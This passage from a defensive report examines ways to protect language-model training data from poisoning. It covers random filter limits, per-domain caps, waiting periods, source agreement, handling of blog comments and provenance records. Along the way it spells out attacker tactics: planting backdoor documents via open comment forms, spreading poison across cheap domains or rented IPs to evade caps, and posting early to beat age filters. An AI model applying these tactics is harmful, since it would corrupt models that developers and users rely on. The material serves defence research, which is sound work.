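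If the developer fixes the limit, the attacker places the poison just inside it. The developer would then prefer a slightly stricter limit, and the attacker would follow. Eventually the filter would lose so many honest emails that the developer would do better to loosen it. Ou and Samavi argue that the two sides will almost never settle on one limit, so they had the developer draw the limit at random. They chose the possible limits and their probabilities so that

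harm done by poison placed at a limit × chance that the filter admits it

was the same for every limit. An attacker who knows all the limits and probabilities then gains nothing by preferring one limit to another.

The best version removed 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% of the data, each about a third of the time. The classifier was 86.1% accurate under attack, better than with any fixed limit. With two limits it was 85.6% accurate, and having more than three made little difference. This was one small experiment, and the theory assumes that the poison hardly moves the centre of each class, which is doubtful when poison makes up 20% of the data.

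Randomness helped because the attacker had to choose between mild poison that always passed and stronger poison that often didn't. A source filter doesn't force this choice, since a poisoned page can do the same harm on any site the filter admits. If a developer drops a random half of all sites before training, even an attacker who knows this has to make twice as many attempts, or about 700 well-chosen comments instead of 350. But the developer also loses half the clean sites, which is a large loss for making the attacker post 350 more comments.

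Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, tested randomness and secrecy together. They simulated federated learning with 200 participants, 2.5% to 10% of them hostile. The server combined the participants' updates using Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or Bulyan. In some tests it always used the same rule, and the attacker knew which. In others it picked a rule at random each round, from a set that the attacker either knew or didn't know.

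Zhao and colleagues found that drawing the server's rule from a secret set worked best against attacks designed for particular rules. An attacker who doesn't know the set has to guess which attack will do the most harm on average. All the arrangements worked about equally well against attacks that ignored the server's rule, so a test using only those attacks would not have shown the difference.

Choosing a rule at random can still be worse than openly using the best one. In Fang and colleagues' digit experiment, the attack designed for Krum caused 70% error on a server using Krum and 15% on one using the trimmed mean. If the server tossed a coin before training to choose between the two rules, this attack would cause 42.5% error on average. A server that openly used the trimmed mean had 25% error under the attack designed for it. Zhao and colleagues' server switched rules every round, which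 also interrupted the attack, so the comparison isn't exact. But adding a weak filter just to make the choice less predictable could easily weaken the defense.

### Caps per source

A cap on the number of documents from each source makes an attack harder even when the cap is public. If an attack needs 250 documents and each domain may supply 10, the attacker needs 25 domains. In general, an attack that needs n poisoned documents under a cap of m requires n/m domains, rounded up.

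A cap also removes pages from honest sites, especially large ones. The table shows an invented crawl of 1,000 sites: 10 with 100,000 pages each, 90 with 1,000 and 900 with 20. It assumes that the attacker owns the domains, that each domain costs $10 a year, and that all the attacker's pages pass the other filters.

| Cap per domain | Honest pages kept | Domains for 250 poisoned documents | Cost | Domains for 10,000 poisoned documents | Cost |
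|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | $10 | 1 | $10 |
| 10,000 | 18.8% | 1 | $10 | 1 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 1 | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 3 | $30 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 25 | $250 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

With the strictest cap, the developer discards more than 99% of the honest pages to make a simple backdoor cost the attacker $250. A newspaper with 100,000 articles would contribute only ten. A crawl with fewer giant sites would lose a smaller share of its honest pages, but the attacker would still pay $250.

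The cap doesn't stop an attacker who leaves one comment on each of 250 blogs, because no blog exceeds it. It also fails if free subdomains count as separate sources. Counting IP addresses instead of domains would have grouped the Project 2026 websites, almost all of which shared one address. But an attacker could rent 25 addresses for about $775 a month, at the rate of about $31 each that Spamhaus quoted for snowshoe spammers. The rule would also limit many small legitimate sites that share an address with unrelated sites at the same hosting company.

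A more selective approach is to give new domains a low cap and raise it as they age. The filter would then keep most articles from established newspapers, and an attacker would have to plan further ahead or take over an older site.

### Waiting periods and the age of content

An attacker can buy a hundred domains in a day but can't make a crawler have seen them last year. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measured attacks by time instead of by the amount of poison. They defined two quantities, counted in whole periods such as months:

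earliness = last month of data collection − month of the first poisoned item + 1

duration = month of the last poisoned item − month of the first + 1

The attacker may add or remove any amount of data during the attack but can't falsify when an item became available.

Their defence resembles voting across separate parts of the data, but it divides the data by month instead of by domain. The developer trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24 models. If an attack began in the last eight months, the 16 older models are clean. Suppose those 16 vote 13 to 3 for the right answer. Even if all eight newer models vote for the wrong answer, the right answer still wins by 13 to 11.

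Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time. With 24 monthly models, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection. It also covered attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months at any point in the two years. All the models used the same older language model, RoBERTa, to process the headlines, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in RoBERTa's training data.

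The results also suggest that a waiting period would harm a model's knowledge of current events more than its knowledge of travel. A model trained on the latest month recognised 59.0% of world news headlines, but one trained on the latest twelve months recognised 25.6%. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%.

The simplest age filter for a web corpus would admit only text that a crawler first collected at least a year ago. An attacker who knows this can plant the poison a year early. That may cost no extra money, because domain registrations normally last at least a year. But it delays the attack and gives moderators and researchers longer to notice the site. The delay is much less useful if nobody is checking for such sites.

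The developer also needs dates that the attacker can't choose. The owner of the motoring blog can print any date on a post, so the date when a crawler first saw the text is safer. Wang and Feizi suggest using it when data collection is continuous. The developer needs this date for each piece of text, because everything on a fifteen-year-old lapsed domain may be new, and an old article may have a comment from yesterday.

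### Agreement between independent sources

A developer could also admit a claim only if it appears in several independent sources. If the rule requires five sites, an attacker without access to other sites would have to buy five domains, which would cost $50 at the same assumed price. Satisfying the rule would cost more if only long-established sites with different owners counted.

Copying can make one source look like many. A program that only counted sites might treat the Pravda network as 150 independent sources for something one person wrote, and would make the same mistake with newspapers that print a news agency's story. Removing near-copies before counting would help in both cases, unless an attacker reworded each copy. Tracing each claim to its first appearance would be a better check, though sites often don't cite where they got a story.

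Requiring sources to agree works best on subjects that many honest sites cover, because an attacker can't easily get those sites to support a false claim. It works worst in data voids, where few sites cover the subject. For Volnoye, five planted reports might satisfy the rule, while a true report from the only journalist in the area would not. The rule also can't be applied to a backdoor document that makes no factual claim.

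Nobody seems to have tested this rule on a web-scale corpus. Narang and colleagues had promising results when they required agreement between sources, but they used a few fixed ones and the attacker couldn't add more.

### Comments, open forms and older copies

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to counter comment poisoning, but didn't test any of them. The first is to recognise comments during text extraction and either remove them or filter them separately, for example by quality or age. The second is to down-weight or flag pages that accept posts without a login. The third is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat new user-submitted text as higher risk.

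The next table gives estimates of how each change would affect an attacker who already knows which pages pass the existing filters. The assumptions in the second column are invented, so the figures only illustrate the calculation.

| Change | Assumption | Attempts for 250 poisoned documents | How an informed attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All comments treated as part of the page | About 350 | No change needed |
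| Remove comments | The program misses one comment in 20 | About 7,000 | Find sites where it regularly misses them |
| Down-weight open pages | The developer keeps one open page in ten | About 3,500 | Open accounts on other sites |
| Compare copies | Half the comments last until the next crawl | About 700 | Post early and wait |

Removing comments looks like the strongest option because it keeps the motoring blog's article and discards only what strangers wrote underneath. The attacker can't change how the blog's software marks comments. But the estimate of 7,000 depends on the program's mistakes being random. WordPress appears on 85.2% of the pages with comment software that Graf and colleagues counted, so a developer might start by recognising only WordPress comments. That would leave roughly 17,900 pages in the sample with open forms on other software. If 5.5% of them passed the remaining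 filters, the attacker would have nearly 1,000 suitable pages in a small part of a single crawl.

The program would also have to treat forums differently, because visitors write nearly everything on them. Removing all user-submitted text would discard useful answers to technical questions along with the poison.

Down-weighting open pages is easier and affects less than 1% of the crawl. If an attacker moves to sites that require accounts, those sites can ban the attacker's accounts. The owner of the motoring blog could avoid the down-weighting by requiring a login.

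Comparing copies of a page from different crawls works as a waiting period for comments. It can't help with a page crawled only once, and an old comment may be as false as a new one. The Olmo 3 team's deduplication conflicts with this approach because it keeps the most recent version from each group of near-copies, which is the one most likely to contain a new comment. Keeping only passages that appear in two crawls several months apart would avoid this problem but also lose recent corrections.

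Website software could prevent some of this poisoning before a crawler arrives. In tests by Graf and colleagues, WordPress's default settings allowed comments from people who hadn't logged in. WordPress ran 66,541 of the 84,429 pages with open forms that they counted. Requiring a login by default could close many of these forms, although some owners would turn the setting off. Limiting how quickly one visitor can post would also make the attack harder.

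### Keeping records so that a developer can undo the damage

Some poison will get past all these measures, so a developer needs to be able to find every document that came from a source that later turns out to be hostile. To do this, the developer has to keep a record of each document's source through the whole pipeline. If deduplication reduces ten copies of an article to one, for example, the developer should keep all ten addresses. Otherwise, a search for the hostile domain may miss text that survived under another site's name. A document that a language model has rewritten also needs a link to the original.

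In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance recommends using trusted sources, keeping detailed records of how an organisation obtained and changed its data, and storing these records in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also lists provenance tracking and digital signatures as recommended practices.

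The guidance is voluntary and mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Advice to use trusted sources is easier for a hospital to follow than for a company training on billions of web pages. A signed ledger can show that nobody has altered the record since the crawl, but not that the motoring blog's owner wrote the comment under the post. Commercial developers of large models have published little about whether they keep records this detailed.

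A good record makes it easy to remove a hostile source from the next corpus, but repairing an existing model is much harder. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could in principle go back to the last copy made before the poison appeared. But if 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through the training data, the first one will appear on average about 0.4% of the way through the run, so developers would have to repeat almost all the training.

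A developer could put less trusted sources in the last tenth of the training run and repeat only that tenth if one turns out to be poisoned. However, this would leave less training on clean data after the poison to weaken it. Further training on clean examples takes less compute than starting again, but it is unreliable. It almost eliminated one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but not the command-line backdoor tested by Hu and colleagues.

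Wang and Feizi suggest combining waiting periods with methods that trace poison after an attack has succeeded. If an attacker has to prepare for nine months and the developer can repair the model in a week, the attack may not be worth the effort. That is plausible for a small classifier that its developer retrains every month. But if a large language model takes months to train, its developer may have to withdraw the poisoned model or keep using it while preparing a replacement.
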